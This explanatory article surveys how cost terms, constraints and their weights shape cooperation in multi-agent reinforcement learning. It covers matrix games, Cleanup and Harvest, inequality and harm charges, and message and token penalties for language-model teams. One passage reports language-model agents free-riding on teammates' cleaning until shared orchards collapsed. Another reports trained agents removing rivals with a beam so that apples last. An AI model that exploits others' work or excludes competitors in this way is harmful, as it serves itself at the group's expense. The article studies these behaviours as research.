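# Cost terms and constraints in multi-agent learning: how they shape cooperation and how their weights are set

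## Learning agents, social dilemmas and the idea of a cost term

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When each agent learns only from its own reward, the group often ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. One common remedy is a cost term, a quantity the designer subtracts from what an agent is trying to maximise so that selfish, wasteful or harmful behaviour scores worse during training. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding how heavily to weight the cost against the reward.

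### Policies, returns and games with several learners

An agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, its reward. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards over an episode, one play of the game from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now.

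In policy-gradient learning, an agent repeatedly plays, estimates which small change to its policy network's parameters would most raise its expected return, and makes that change. This makes actions that tended to precede high returns more likely.

The standard model for several learners is the *Markov game*. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. In most of the games below, an agent sees only part of the state. Because each agent's reward depends on what all of them do, the best policy for one agent shifts whenever another learns something. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) calls this the moving-target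 problem. An *independent learner* ignores this problem and treats the other agents as part of the environment, so it does not account for how its own selfishness changes what they later learn to do.

### Greed, fear and three small games

The smallest interesting case has two players, one move each, and two actions: cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe it. *R* is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and *P* the punishment when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* (temptation) and the cooperator gets *S* (sucker). The game is a *social dilemma* when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when the players also have some reason to defect. (The condition on 2R rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns at exploiting each other.)

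That reason can be greed or fear. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by not being the one exploited. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, fix R at 3 and P at 1 and vary the other two payoffs to get the three standard games:

| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
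| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A little algebra shows what an independent learner does in each. Suppose one player cooperates with probability *x* and the other with probability *y*. If the first player raises *x* slightly, its expected payoff changes at the rate

−[ y(T − R) + (1 − y)(P − S) ]

which is minus greed, weighted by the chance that the other player cooperates, minus fear, weighted by the chance that it defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both are 1, so the rate is −1 whatever the other player does. Every gradient step lowers cooperation, even from a starting point where both players cooperate 99% of the time. In Stag Hunt the rate is 2y − 1, so a learner moves towards cooperation if its partner already cooperates more than half the time and away from it otherwise. In Chicken it is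 1 − 1.5y: a learner gives way to a frequent defector and exploits a frequent cooperator.

Baumann and colleagues' simulations fit this closely. Two learners, each starting with a 25% chance of cooperating, played 4,000 episodes of each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the probability of mutual cooperation ended at 0.004%, and *social welfare*, the sum of all agents' returns from the environment, ended at 2.02 out of a possible 6. Stag Hunt went equally badly, as expected when the initial chance of cooperating is below one half; starting above one half would have led to mutual cooperation. Chicken ended with mutual cooperation at 3.7% but welfare at 5.44, close to the 5.5 that one defector and one cooperator earn together.

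Repeating a game often fails to produce cooperation, even though players who meet again can retaliate. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports 25 runs of independent learners on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all of which ended in mutual defection after brief spikes of cooperation while the policies were still nearly random. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 agents on random networks and trained them with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of following a policy gradient. Most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 0.2. They attribute this to two factors. Defecting earns a higher reward than cooperating against any fixed opponent who does not retaliate,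 and an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same retaliator twice in a row.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) reports a clear exception. It simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners, each described by two numbers: its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and its chance after the other defected. The gap between them measures how strongly an agent reciprocates. Cooperating more raises an agent's payoff only if its opponent's gap exceeds c/b, where *c* is what the giver loses from a cooperative act and *b* is what the receiver gains. When all agents learned at the same speed, the population converged on always defecting. When their speeds varied widely, it reached "generous tit-for-tat", a strategy of returning cooperation and sometimes forgiving defection. The slow learners had kept reciprocating strongly while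 all the agents were becoming less forgiving, and that was enough to lead the others to cooperate. Unlike ordinary learners, these agents know their exact gradient against the entire population, so the result is better read as a limit on the rule than as a practical solution.

### Cleanup and Harvest

A matrix game leaves out most of what makes cooperation hard in practice. In a richer environment, agents have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to, and the damage from defection may come long after the gain. Most experiments therefore use grid worlds, two of which are especially common. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules of both for five agents.

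In *Cleanup*, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. The apples grow in a field, but only if a separate river is clean enough. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step, and once it covers 40% of the river, no apples grow. Each episode starts in that state, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans the river. Cleaning brings no reward and takes the agent away from the apples. This makes *Cleanup* a public goods problem, because a few agents must do work that benefits everyone.

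In *Harvest*, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. It is 0.05 per step with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. If an agent eats the last apple in a patch, the patch never grows back. This is a commons problem, in which agents cooperate by eating fewer apples than they could.

Both games also give the agents a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Other implementations differ. The version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) deducts 1 point for every use of the cleaning beam, so contributing directly lowers an agent's own score. In the version of Harvest in *Gossip Agents* (2026), the beam removes a rival from play for a while. Earlier work on that version found that agents eventually make the apples last by removing competitors rather than by holding back. Because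 of these differences, scores from different papers are rarely comparable, and apples that last are weak evidence of cooperation unless one knows what the beam does.

The concepts of greed and fear also apply to games with many players. Researchers train some policies to cooperate and others to defect, mix them in varying proportions, and compare their rewards. Fear is present if defectors earn more than cooperators when few agents cooperate, and greed is present if they do so when many cooperate. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of fast versions of these games, found greed in Cleanup, because at least three agents must clean before apples grow, and after that a defector can eat without working. In their open-field Harvest they found fear, because a single defector ruins patches that the others were sparing. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest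 Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained their own policies and found that defecting in Harvest brought an agent more reward than cooperating, however many others defected. Whether a game shows greed or fear evidently depends on which policies are used to represent cooperation and defection.

Selfish learners do badly in both games. In the *SocialJax* experiments, independent learners scored 0 in Cleanup and 67 in open-field Harvest, compared with 970 and 420 when all agents trained on one common reward. Larger groups also do worse in Harvest. When Willis and colleagues added agents one at a time, groups of two to four sustained the orchard in all five runs, while groups of five to seven stripped it. An agent that eats an apple gets all of it, but the whole group shares the loss of future growth, so each agent bears less of the damage it causes as the group grows.

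Current language models have the same problem without any training on the games. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules to discover. Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played five trials. With nearly every model, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." No team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. Claude Opus 5.5 lasted longest, until its copies concluded that the others would take whatever they left. The ranking of models is rough because each game had only three random set-ups, but the overall pattern is clear.

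### Return minus coefficient times cost

A cost term changes what a learner maximises. Write G for an agent's return, C for the cost it runs up over an episode, and E for the expected value. The agent then maximises

E[G] − α · E[C]

where α, the *cost coefficient*, is a fixed number that sets the weight of cost against reward. (Some papers call it a regularisation coefficient.) Policy-gradient learning needs no new machinery for this: the direction of improvement is the gradient of the return minus α times the gradient of the cost. With α at zero the selfish learner is back. As α grows, the agent gives up more and more reward to avoid cost, until it may do nothing except avoid cost.

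Three questions sort out the many versions of this formula. *Who is charged?* It may be each agent for itself, or a planner above the agents, or an agent that pays others to behave. *For what?* Designers have charged for selfish acts, for messages, for payments and for harm to the team. Hughes and colleagues, for instance, charge each agent for inequality, using two cost terms at once:

utility = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

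An agent with 10 points among four others with 6 each is ahead by 4 on average, and with β = 0.05 it loses 0.2 points. If it were 4 points behind each of the others, with α = 5 it would lose 20. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with these two values, which they found by trying many. The theory of the game had not predicted that one coefficient would need to be a hundred times the other.

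*Is the weight a fixed price, or does it follow from a limit?* A price is what the formula above describes: the designer picks α, and however much cost the agent then finds worthwhile is what results. With a limit, the designer instead picks a number *d* and has the agent

maximise E[G], subject to E[C] ≤ d

A constraint sets a limit *d* on the amount of cost, and the weight is whatever keeps the cost within that limit. A training algorithm can find this weight by adjusting it as it goes, in which case the weight is called a multiplier. A fixed weight α instead sets how much reward makes up for a unit of cost, so a designer who multiplies every reward by ten must also multiply α by ten to get the same behaviour, while *d* stays the same. A fixed weight also doesn't guarantee that the cost stays below any given amount, because an agent that discovers a more rewarding way to incur the cost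 will incur more of it.

A cost term and a constraint can be used together. Baumann and colleagues add a planner that rewards and punishes the players. They point out that an unrestricted planner could resolve any dilemma by paying each player the sum of the others' earnings. To make the problem realistic, they charge the planner for its payments at a coefficient of 0.0002 and cap each payment or fine at 3. The cap is stricter than a limit on expected cost because it applies to every payment rather than to the average.

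### Two different aims

Papers on cost terms have two aims that are easy to confuse because the formula looks the same in both. Du and colleagues divide the field into two branches, which helps to separate these aims. Agents have individual rewards that may conflict in one branch and share a single team reward in the other.

When rewards conflict, the aim is to get self-interested agents to cooperate, and the cost term is mostly a means to that end. For example, a penalty for being four points ahead is meant to change behaviour, since the lead is not a problem in itself. The penalty is judged by whether social welfare rises. There is rarely a natural limit to use as a constraint. In an apple-harvesting game, for instance, there is no obvious level of inequality that should be allowed.

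A team with a shared reward has no greed or fear for a cost term to remove. Warehouse robots that are all rewarded for the same deliveries may still collide, though, and a designer may want to keep collisions below some rate while deliveries stay high. This cost matters in itself, and the designer often knows in advance how much of it is tolerable. The obvious way to state the requirement is therefore a limit that applies however high the return is.

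Evidence about cooperation therefore transfers poorly to safety, and vice versa. A coefficient that makes defectors cooperate has not been shown to keep anyone safe, and a method that keeps a cooperative team under a collision limit may not help when agents gain by exploiting each other. Giving all agents the same reward does not solve every problem of cooperation either. In the *SocialJax* version of Cleanup, agents whose reward counted a teammate's apple half as much as their own scored 1,780, compared with 970 for agents with a fully common reward. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to credit assignment. When all agents receive the same reward, an agent cannot easily tell whether its own work earned it, and some learn to do nothing.

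## Charging an agent for its own selfish conduct

The simplest cost term is a flat charge, a fixed amount *w* that the designer subtracts from an agent's reward whenever it defects. In a two-player game, a few lines of algebra give the smallest charge that deters defection. The same algebra extends to charges for inequality and harm.

### A flat charge for each defection

With the charge in place, defecting against a cooperator pays T − w and defecting against a defector pays P − w. Cooperating still pays R or S. Cooperation becomes *dominant*, meaning better whatever the other player does, when R > T − w and S > P − w. Rearranging gives

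w > T − R  and  w > P − S

so the charge has to exceed both greed and fear.

| Game | Greed | Fear | Charge needed | Charge needed with all payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Stag Hunt | −1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The last column follows because greed and fear are differences between payoffs, which grow tenfold when the payoffs do.

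The effect of a smaller charge depends on the game. If the partner cooperates with probability *y*, a learner's payoff now changes with its own cooperation at the rate

w − [ y(T − R) + (1 − y)(P − S) ]

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner's expected gain from cooperating rather than defecting is w − 1, where w is the charge for defecting. This holds whatever its partner does, so a charge of 0.9 slows the drift into defection without stopping it. In Stag Hunt the gain is w + 2y − 1, where *y* is the partner's chance of cooperating, so even a small charge lowers the *y* at which a learner starts to cooperate more. Two learners that each begin with a 25% chance of cooperating, like those in Baumann and colleagues' simulations, need a charge just above 0.5, about half of what would make cooperation dominant. In Chicken, a charge of 0.25 means that a player exploits only a partner who cooperates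 more than five times in six, compared with two times in three without the charge.

Once both players cooperate, neither pays anything, so in these small games a charge far above the threshold does no damage.

### Charging for inequality

A flat charge requires someone to label each act as cooperation or defection, but the inequality charge that Hughes and colleagues used does not. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed its formula for human players in 1999, in which α weights being behind and β weights being ahead.

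In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the players' payoffs differ only when one defects and the other cooperates. The gap is then T − S = 4, so the defector ends up with 4 − 4β and the cooperator with −4α. A player whose partner cooperates does better to cooperate as well if R > T − β(T − S), that is, if

β > (T − R)/(T − S) = 1/4

When β is above 1/4, mutual cooperation is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own choice. The threshold stays the same if every payoff grows tenfold, because the payoff inequality that β multiplies also grows tenfold.

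Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any values of α and β. Both players earn 1, so there is no inequality to penalize, and a player who switched to cooperation alone would get −4α. A large enough β therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in effect, into a Stag Hunt. Aversion to being behind makes mutual defection harder to leave, because it raises fear from 1 to 1 + 4α. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, a learner moves towards cooperation if its partner cooperates more than half the time. With α = 5, the partner would have to cooperate more than 95% of the time.

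Aversion to being behind can still be useful in games where agents can punish each other. An agent penalized heavily for trailing gains by fining whoever is ahead, and the fines make overharvesting less attractive. Hughes and colleagues tested both kinds of aversion in groups of five. In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead produced a large collective return, with two agents consistently cleaning the river, while aversion to being behind did not help. In Harvest, aversion to being ahead brought a small improvement and aversion to being behind a much larger one, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined the overharvesters and the orchard survived, although the group lost a great deal of reward to fines.

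Hughes and colleagues attribute the contrast to what cooperation requires in each game. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can shrink its lead by cleaning, which creates apples for others to eat. In Harvest, cooperating means holding back from harvesting, and how that affects an agent's lead depends on how the apples are distributed at that moment. A fine, by contrast, comes just when an agent is overharvesting.

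When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequality charge, its benefit disappeared in both games. With a prompt charge, learners don't have to connect eating an apple now with an empty orchard much later.

Their β of 0.05 cannot be compared directly with the 1/4 derived above. Rewards in these games arrive at different moments, so each agent compares running totals that fade over time, and it is charged again at every step. If the totals kept 95% of their value from one step to the next, the charges for a lead of one apple over everyone else would be 0.05, then 0.0475, and so on, adding up to one point, the full value of the apple. The total charge therefore depends on the rate of fading as much as on β.

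### Altruism combined with fairness

An inequality penalty does not depend on the group's total payoff. An agent can instead maximise its own payoff plus *a* times its partner's. Against a cooperator, cooperating then yields 3 + 3*a* and defecting yields 4. Against a defector, cooperating yields 4*a* and defecting yields 1 + *a*. Cooperating is better in both cases once *a* exceeds 1/3. Altruism can therefore remove mutual defection as an equilibrium, which inequity aversion cannot do.

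Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined the two motives in one formula. For two agents it is

utility = [ m · own^ρ + (1 − m) · other^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

where "own" and "other" are the agents' returns, *m* is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ controls the dislike of inequality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum and inequality does not matter. (The paper's text puts this point at ρ = 0, but its formula puts it at 1.) Lower values of ρ penalise unequal returns more. Take an agent with m = 0.3 that earns 12 while its partner earns 4. The weighted sum is 6.4, but with ρ = 0.2 the utility is only 5.7, so the formula contains a hidden charge of 0.7 for the inequality. An equal split of the same 16 points would be worth 8.

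Wei and colleagues searched for the best coefficients and chose m = 0.3 in both games, with ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. An agent with m = 0.3 cares more than twice as much about its partner's return as about its own. The main comparisons used two agents, and in Cleanup the cleaning beam failed half the time:

| Agents | Cleanup: reward per step | Cleanup: runs in which both cleaned | Harvest: reward per step |
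|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |

The Harvest column is weak evidence because it comes from a single run of each method. The Cleanup result is firmer, although the margin narrowed when the beam worked reliably. Both agents then cleaned in six of ten runs, compared with three for the inequity-averse pairs.

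Wei and colleagues varied one coefficient at a time. More altruism increased the total amount of cleaning, but at the extreme one agent did most of it and rewards became very unequal. A stronger preference for fairness left the total unchanged and divided the cleaning more evenly. In Harvest, fairness made almost no difference until they set ρ to −10, and even then the orchard declined. Altruism was evidently the main reason agents cooperated, since fairness mostly changed how they divided the cleaning.

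Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, built fairness in differently, by having agents maximise logarithms of returns. An extra apple then counts for more when it goes to an agent with few. If each player maximises the log of its own payoff plus *a* times the log of its partner's, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at

a = (log T − log R)/(log R − log S)

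whenever T exceeds R. For the Chicken game above this is 0.38, and it stays at 0.38 when every payoff grows tenfold. Adding a constant to every payoff does change it, however. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, S is zero and has no logarithm, so the payoffs must be shifted upwards before the formula applies. Adding 1 to each gives a threshold of 0.16, and adding 10 gives 0.28. A flat charge has the opposite weakness, since a constant leaves its threshold alone and a change of scale does not. The plain altruism threshold, (T − R)/(R − S), survives both.

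In Cleanup with seven agents, Xu and colleagues got the best harvest at a = 0.7. At 0.2 the agents were too selfish to coordinate the cleaning. At 1, where every agent pursues the same group objective, both the harvest and the equality of rewards were the worst of any setting. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor results at 1 to the same credit-assignment problem that held back the fully common reward in *SocialJax*. The best weights do not transfer between papers. Xu and colleagues' agents weight others' log returns at 0.7 times their own, while Wei and colleagues' agents weight a partner's return at more than twice their own.

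### Charging for the harm done to others

All the coefficients so far came from a threshold that holds only in a small game or from trial and error in a large one. Economics offers a way to derive the charge instead. An *externality* is an effect on others that the person causing it does not pay for, and a *Pigouvian tax*, after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges for exactly that effect. For a learning agent this means

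utility = own reward − (what the others would have earned − what they do earn)

where "would have earned" refers to some benchmark action by the agent, such as cooperating. The cost coefficient is simply 1, and the size of the charge follows from the harm.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects lowers its partner's payoff by 3, from 3 to 0 if the partner cooperates and from 4 to 1 if the partner defects. Charging the agent for this harm reduces its payoff for defecting to 1 or −2, respectively, while cooperating still yields 3 or 0. If all payoffs are multiplied by ten, the charge automatically rises to 30.

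In a social dilemma, charging an agent for the full harm it does always makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Defecting against a cooperator does harm R − S, so the charge deters it when R > T − (R − S), or 2R > T + S, which is part of the definition of a social dilemma. The charge does not always lead agents to mutual cooperation, however. In Stag Hunt, a player facing a defector gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − 1 = 0 by defecting. The payoffs are equal because the charge ties each agent's interest to the group's total, which is 2 either way.

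It also matters which loss the designer measures. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, define an agent's externality as the drop in *total* welfare, including the agent's own reward, when it departs from the best joint behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the charge would be 2, which is enough. If T were 5, the total would fall only from 6 to 5. The defector would pay 1, keep 4, and still prefer defecting to the 3 it gets for cooperating. Counting the offender's own gain as a benefit to the group makes the charge too small just when temptation is strongest. (The paper's printed formula also adds this quantity to the reward, where a tax has to subtract it.)

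The *LOPT* method trains a separate planner to set taxes instead of calculating externalities directly. The planner sees the full state of the game and every agent's action, and its reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards. It taxes each agent's reward at one rate and hands out the proceeds at another. In a game where one agent can leave a room only if others accept a small penalty to pull a lever, the agents reached the best possible total reward. In Cleanup with five agents, the method beat three others. In one Cleanup episode that Hua and colleagues examined, the planner taxed two full-time harvesters heavily and gave a full-time cleaner large allowances. These results support learned taxes as a way to raise welfare, but they are weaker evidence that the taxes match the harm agents cause, because the theorem linking taxes to harm leaves out the agents' influence on one another.

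Calculating the harm directly requires a lot of information. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) adapts a standard method from auction theory. At each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible joint action, and a central mechanism carries out the one with the highest total value. The mechanism then charges each agent the difference between the best outcome the others could have had without that agent and the outcome they get. Under certain assumptions, an agent does best to report its values truthfully if the others do.

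The reports must account for future effects, since an action's harm may appear much later. Ng and colleagues first define the reports for agents that fully understand the environment; agents with less knowledge must learn approximations. Agents must also agree on what their reports include. In one example, two agents stand at a tunnel that only one can enter, with a treasure at the end worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first enters and pays 90. If the first subtracts the expected payment and reports 10, while the second still reports 90, the treasure goes to the second agent, which values it less.

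A learned estimate of harm requires less information. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) trains a network to predict how one agent's action changes another's expected return, compared with the average over the first agent's usual behaviour. The paper uses this estimate to make agents reciprocate help and harm, but it could also set a charge. An agent that habitually defects would then be charged nothing for defecting, because that is its usual behaviour, and would receive a credit whenever it cooperated. Because the average doesn't depend on the current action, subtracting it changes the size of the charge but not which action is best for the agent. The estimate still requires access to the full state, all actions and all rewards, which the paper's agents have.

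### Charging for power over a teammate

A team that shares one reward can have a weakness of a different kind. If its most productive routine depends on every member, a single faulty or hostile member can ruin the result for all. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, add a cost term for this dependence. They define the power of agent *j* over agent *i* as

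power = i's expected return − i's expected return if j spends one step doing what hurts i most

Agent *i* maximises its task return minus λ times the power that others hold over it, summed over the steps of the episode. With more than two agents, the penalty uses the average over teammates. The penalty falls on the exposed agent, which gives it a reason to avoid situations where a teammate could do it great damage.

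Li and Dennis illustrate this with a one-step game. Action X earns 3, or 0 if the other player attacks, while action Y always earns 2. The penalty makes X worth 3 − 3λ, so Y becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 1/3. Here λ can be read as the probability that the other player attacks, because X would then earn 3 − 3λ on average. Li and Dennis prove a version of this for longer games. A designer can therefore choose an initial λ by estimating how often a teammate will fail, whereas most cost terms provide no such starting point.

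They measured the trade-off in a cooking game. Two agents make soup from different ingredients, and each has a private pot some distance away as well as access to a shared pot nearby. The team makes nine soups if one agent uses the shared pot, but the other can then spoil a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. It makes eight if both use their private pots. With λ = 0.25, averages over five runs changed as follows:

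| | No power penalty | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 104.9 | 94.4 |
| Power over agent 0 | 217 | 86 |
| Power over agent 1 | 204 | 77 |

The team lost 10% of its reward but cut each agent's exposure by about 60%. By these figures, the tradeoff is worthwhile for any λ above roughly 0.08.

In a second version, mixing ingredients caused an explosion that subtracted 100,000 points, and Li and Dennis lowered λ to 0.0001. When they computed the penalty at every step, even this tiny coefficient was enough to reduce power over each agent to less than 140, from averages of about 140,000 and 242,000 without the penalty, and the task reward was 94.2. A simpler method, which lets an adversary act during training with probability λ, left power over one agent near 300,000 on average, because attacks were too rare to learn from. The more reliable method needs a simulator that can return to an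 earlier state and try other actions to find the most harmful one.

### How much the designer must already know

An obvious objection to these charges is that they are circular, since the designer must already know which conduct is selfish and could simply use that knowledge to program the agents to cooperate.

The objection is largely right about a flat charge. Picking an apple in Harvest is harmless in a dense patch but ruinous in a sparse one. When Hughes and colleagues needed cooperative agents for a comparison, they used their knowledge of how apples regrow to alter the game so that some agents couldn't pick apples in sparse areas. Labelling mistakes also weaken the charge. Suppose a detector catches a fraction *p* of defections and wrongly flags a fraction *q* of cooperative acts. The expected charge for defecting is then only w(p − q) higher than for cooperating, so the required charge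 rises by a factor of 1/(p − q). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, it doubles. If *q* exceeds *p*, the charge encourages defection.

Charges on outcomes don't need the labels, but they require an assumption about which outcomes indicate selfishness. Inequality is an imperfect sign, because a charge on it doesn't penalize two agents that strip an orchard evenly. In Wei and colleagues' Harvest experiment, the selfish pair depleted the orchard while scoring 0.99 out of 1 for equality.

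These charges also require agents to observe one another's rewards, which may be private. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies how agents can cooperate without that information. The designer also has to supply the weights, but can find them with a search. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), a small network turns the agents' recent or expected rewards into an extra reward, and evolution selects the network's weights by the total return they produce over an episode. The designer no longer has to specify which acts are selfish or how heavily to charge for them, but still has to choose the measure of success and provide the computation for the search.

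Harm charges come closest to answering the objection because they identify selfish acts by their effects, but they require a good model of those effects. This approach helps when the designer can simulate the environment but cannot foresee every way of exploiting it. It helps little when the designer understands the environment as poorly as the agents' behaviour.

These charges do not help with agents the designer does not train. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent that restrains itself cannot regulate others that do not, and Hughes and colleagues found that agents averse to being ahead needed a group of the same kind to sustain cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a charge of 1.5 makes an agent cooperate whatever its partner does. A partner without this charge will defect every time, earning 4 while the restrained agent earns nothing.

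## Charging for messages and computation in agent teams

Agents that share one reward can still send too many messages. Messages use bandwidth, battery power or, between language models, tokens (the word fragments that these models read and write, and that users pay for). If the reward counts only deliveries or correct answers, the team has a reason to send any message that helps even slightly. A cost term on messages makes the team weigh that help against the resources used.

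### What a price per message does

A team of N agents has N(N − 1) one-way channels, so a team of seven has 42. Suppose the team maximises its reward minus λ times the share of channels in use. Keeping one channel open all the time then lowers this objective by λ/42, or about 0.024 points of reward at λ = 1, and is worthwhile only if it raises the team's expected reward by more than that.

Any penalty above zero therefore makes a message not worth sending if it changes nobody's behaviour. The penalty favours messages from agents that have seen something their teammates have not, sent to recipients who would act differently if they knew, while they can still change course.

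*Why and Whom to Communicate?* (Lin, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) describes when agents communicate in teams trained to limit their messages. Agents that had to spread out over a set of landmarks communicated early, while dividing up the landmarks, and then went quiet. Simulated cars communicated mostly at intersections, where collisions were most likely. The evidence for this timing is indirect, consisting largely of landmark coverage and maps of collisions.

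### Two objectives instead of one price

Designers usually limit a team's communication by fixing either the weight λ or a budget, which caps the average share of channels the team may use and is enforced by a multiplier. Lin and colleagues object that both numbers are guesses about how much communication is worth. Their method, COBE, treats reward and communication as separate objectives and looks for a good compromise during training.

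At each time step, the algorithm records the share of channels in use and an estimate of the team's future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It sorts these records into 6 to 20 bands of usage and averages the records in each band. It then drops any band if another has the same or lower usage and the same or higher estimated reward. The remaining points form a curve showing the highest estimated reward found at each level of communication. The algorithm picks the sharpest bend in this curve, where further messages start to add much less reward, and trains the agents towards that level of usage. It recalculates this target from each new batch of experience.

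In one test, seven agents had to cover seven landmarks without colliding. Rewards are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| Method | Reward | Channels used |
|---|---|---|
| COBE | −6.2 | 39% |
| Budget of 40% | −7.8 | 40% |
| Budget of 80% | −7.4 | 80% |
| Fixed price, λ = 0.5 | −7.5 | 89% |
| Fixed price, λ = 1 | −7.9 | 47% |
| Constant broadcasting (TarMAC, an earlier method) | −8.5 | 100% |

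Doubling the message penalty nearly halved the number of messages and lowered the reward by 0.4, which is less than the standard deviation of either result. Doubling the budget raised the reward by 0.4. At λ = 1, the penalty for the extra messages would cancel this gain, so a designer using that penalty would have no reason to prefer either budget.

COBE used almost exactly as many messages as the team with a 40% budget but earned 1.6 points more reward, so the number of messages cannot explain the gap. COBE's agents may have chosen more useful messages, or their training may have been steadier. The comparison covers only two message penalties and two budgets on a single task, so a better-chosen penalty might have done as well.

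COBE also doesn't remove the need to decide what communication is worth. In a predator–prey task, aiming for the bend in the reward–usage curve gave a reward of −7.2 with 38% of channels in use, while aiming for the high-reward end gave −6.5 with 71%. The second team is better if bandwidth is plentiful. The position of the bend depends on how the algorithm scales reward against usage, so that scaling implicitly sets the weight on communication.

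The curve can also mislead because it compares different moments in the game. If agents stop sending messages once they have covered the landmarks, silence will coincide with good prospects without having caused them.

### Token prices for language models

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, train a small controller that decides how three language-model agents communicate. In each round, an agent can work alone, broadcast to everyone, question one teammate, collect everyone's answers, pass its work on for checking, or debate with a partner. The controller maximises

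w₁ × accuracy − w₂ × min(tokens used / 10,000, 1)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are 1.25 and 0.10 for teams built on GPT-OSS-120B, and 1.50 and 0.075 for teams built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The ratio w₂/w₁ determines how much another 1,000 tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer to be worth using, which is at least 0.8 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B teams and 0.5 for Gemini teams. Tokens beyond the first 10,000 add no further penalty.

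The trained controller often had agents work alone on coding problems that one model could already solve, and had them broadcast messages on competition mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the team used 112,000 tokens in total, while other multi-agent methods used 471,000 to 2.71 million. Jiang and colleagues also varied w₁ from 0.5 to 2 while holding w₂ at 0.075, which lowered the penalty for 10,000 tokens from 15% of the reward for a correct answer to just under 4%. Accuracy rose until w₁ reached 1.5 and improved little after that. They report no run without a token penalty, so part of the reduction in tokens may come from the limit of two or three rounds.

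*Agent-GSPO* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that subtracts separate penalties for tokens, turns and repetition. The coefficient on the token penalty can also be a multiplier tied to a budget. With that coefficient set to zero, token use nearly tripled on a knowledge test and accuracy fell. This result needs caution because the paper gives no values for the coefficients, and it names GPT-4 as the model behind every agent without explaining how GPT-4 could be trained when its weights are not public.

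Their formulas also imply that a small token penalty can push towards brevity as strongly as a large one. The method samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the responses are correct and differ only in length, the token penalty multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation, so it cancels out. The same happens when every response is wrong, so on the hardest questions training favours whichever agent gives the shortest wrong response.

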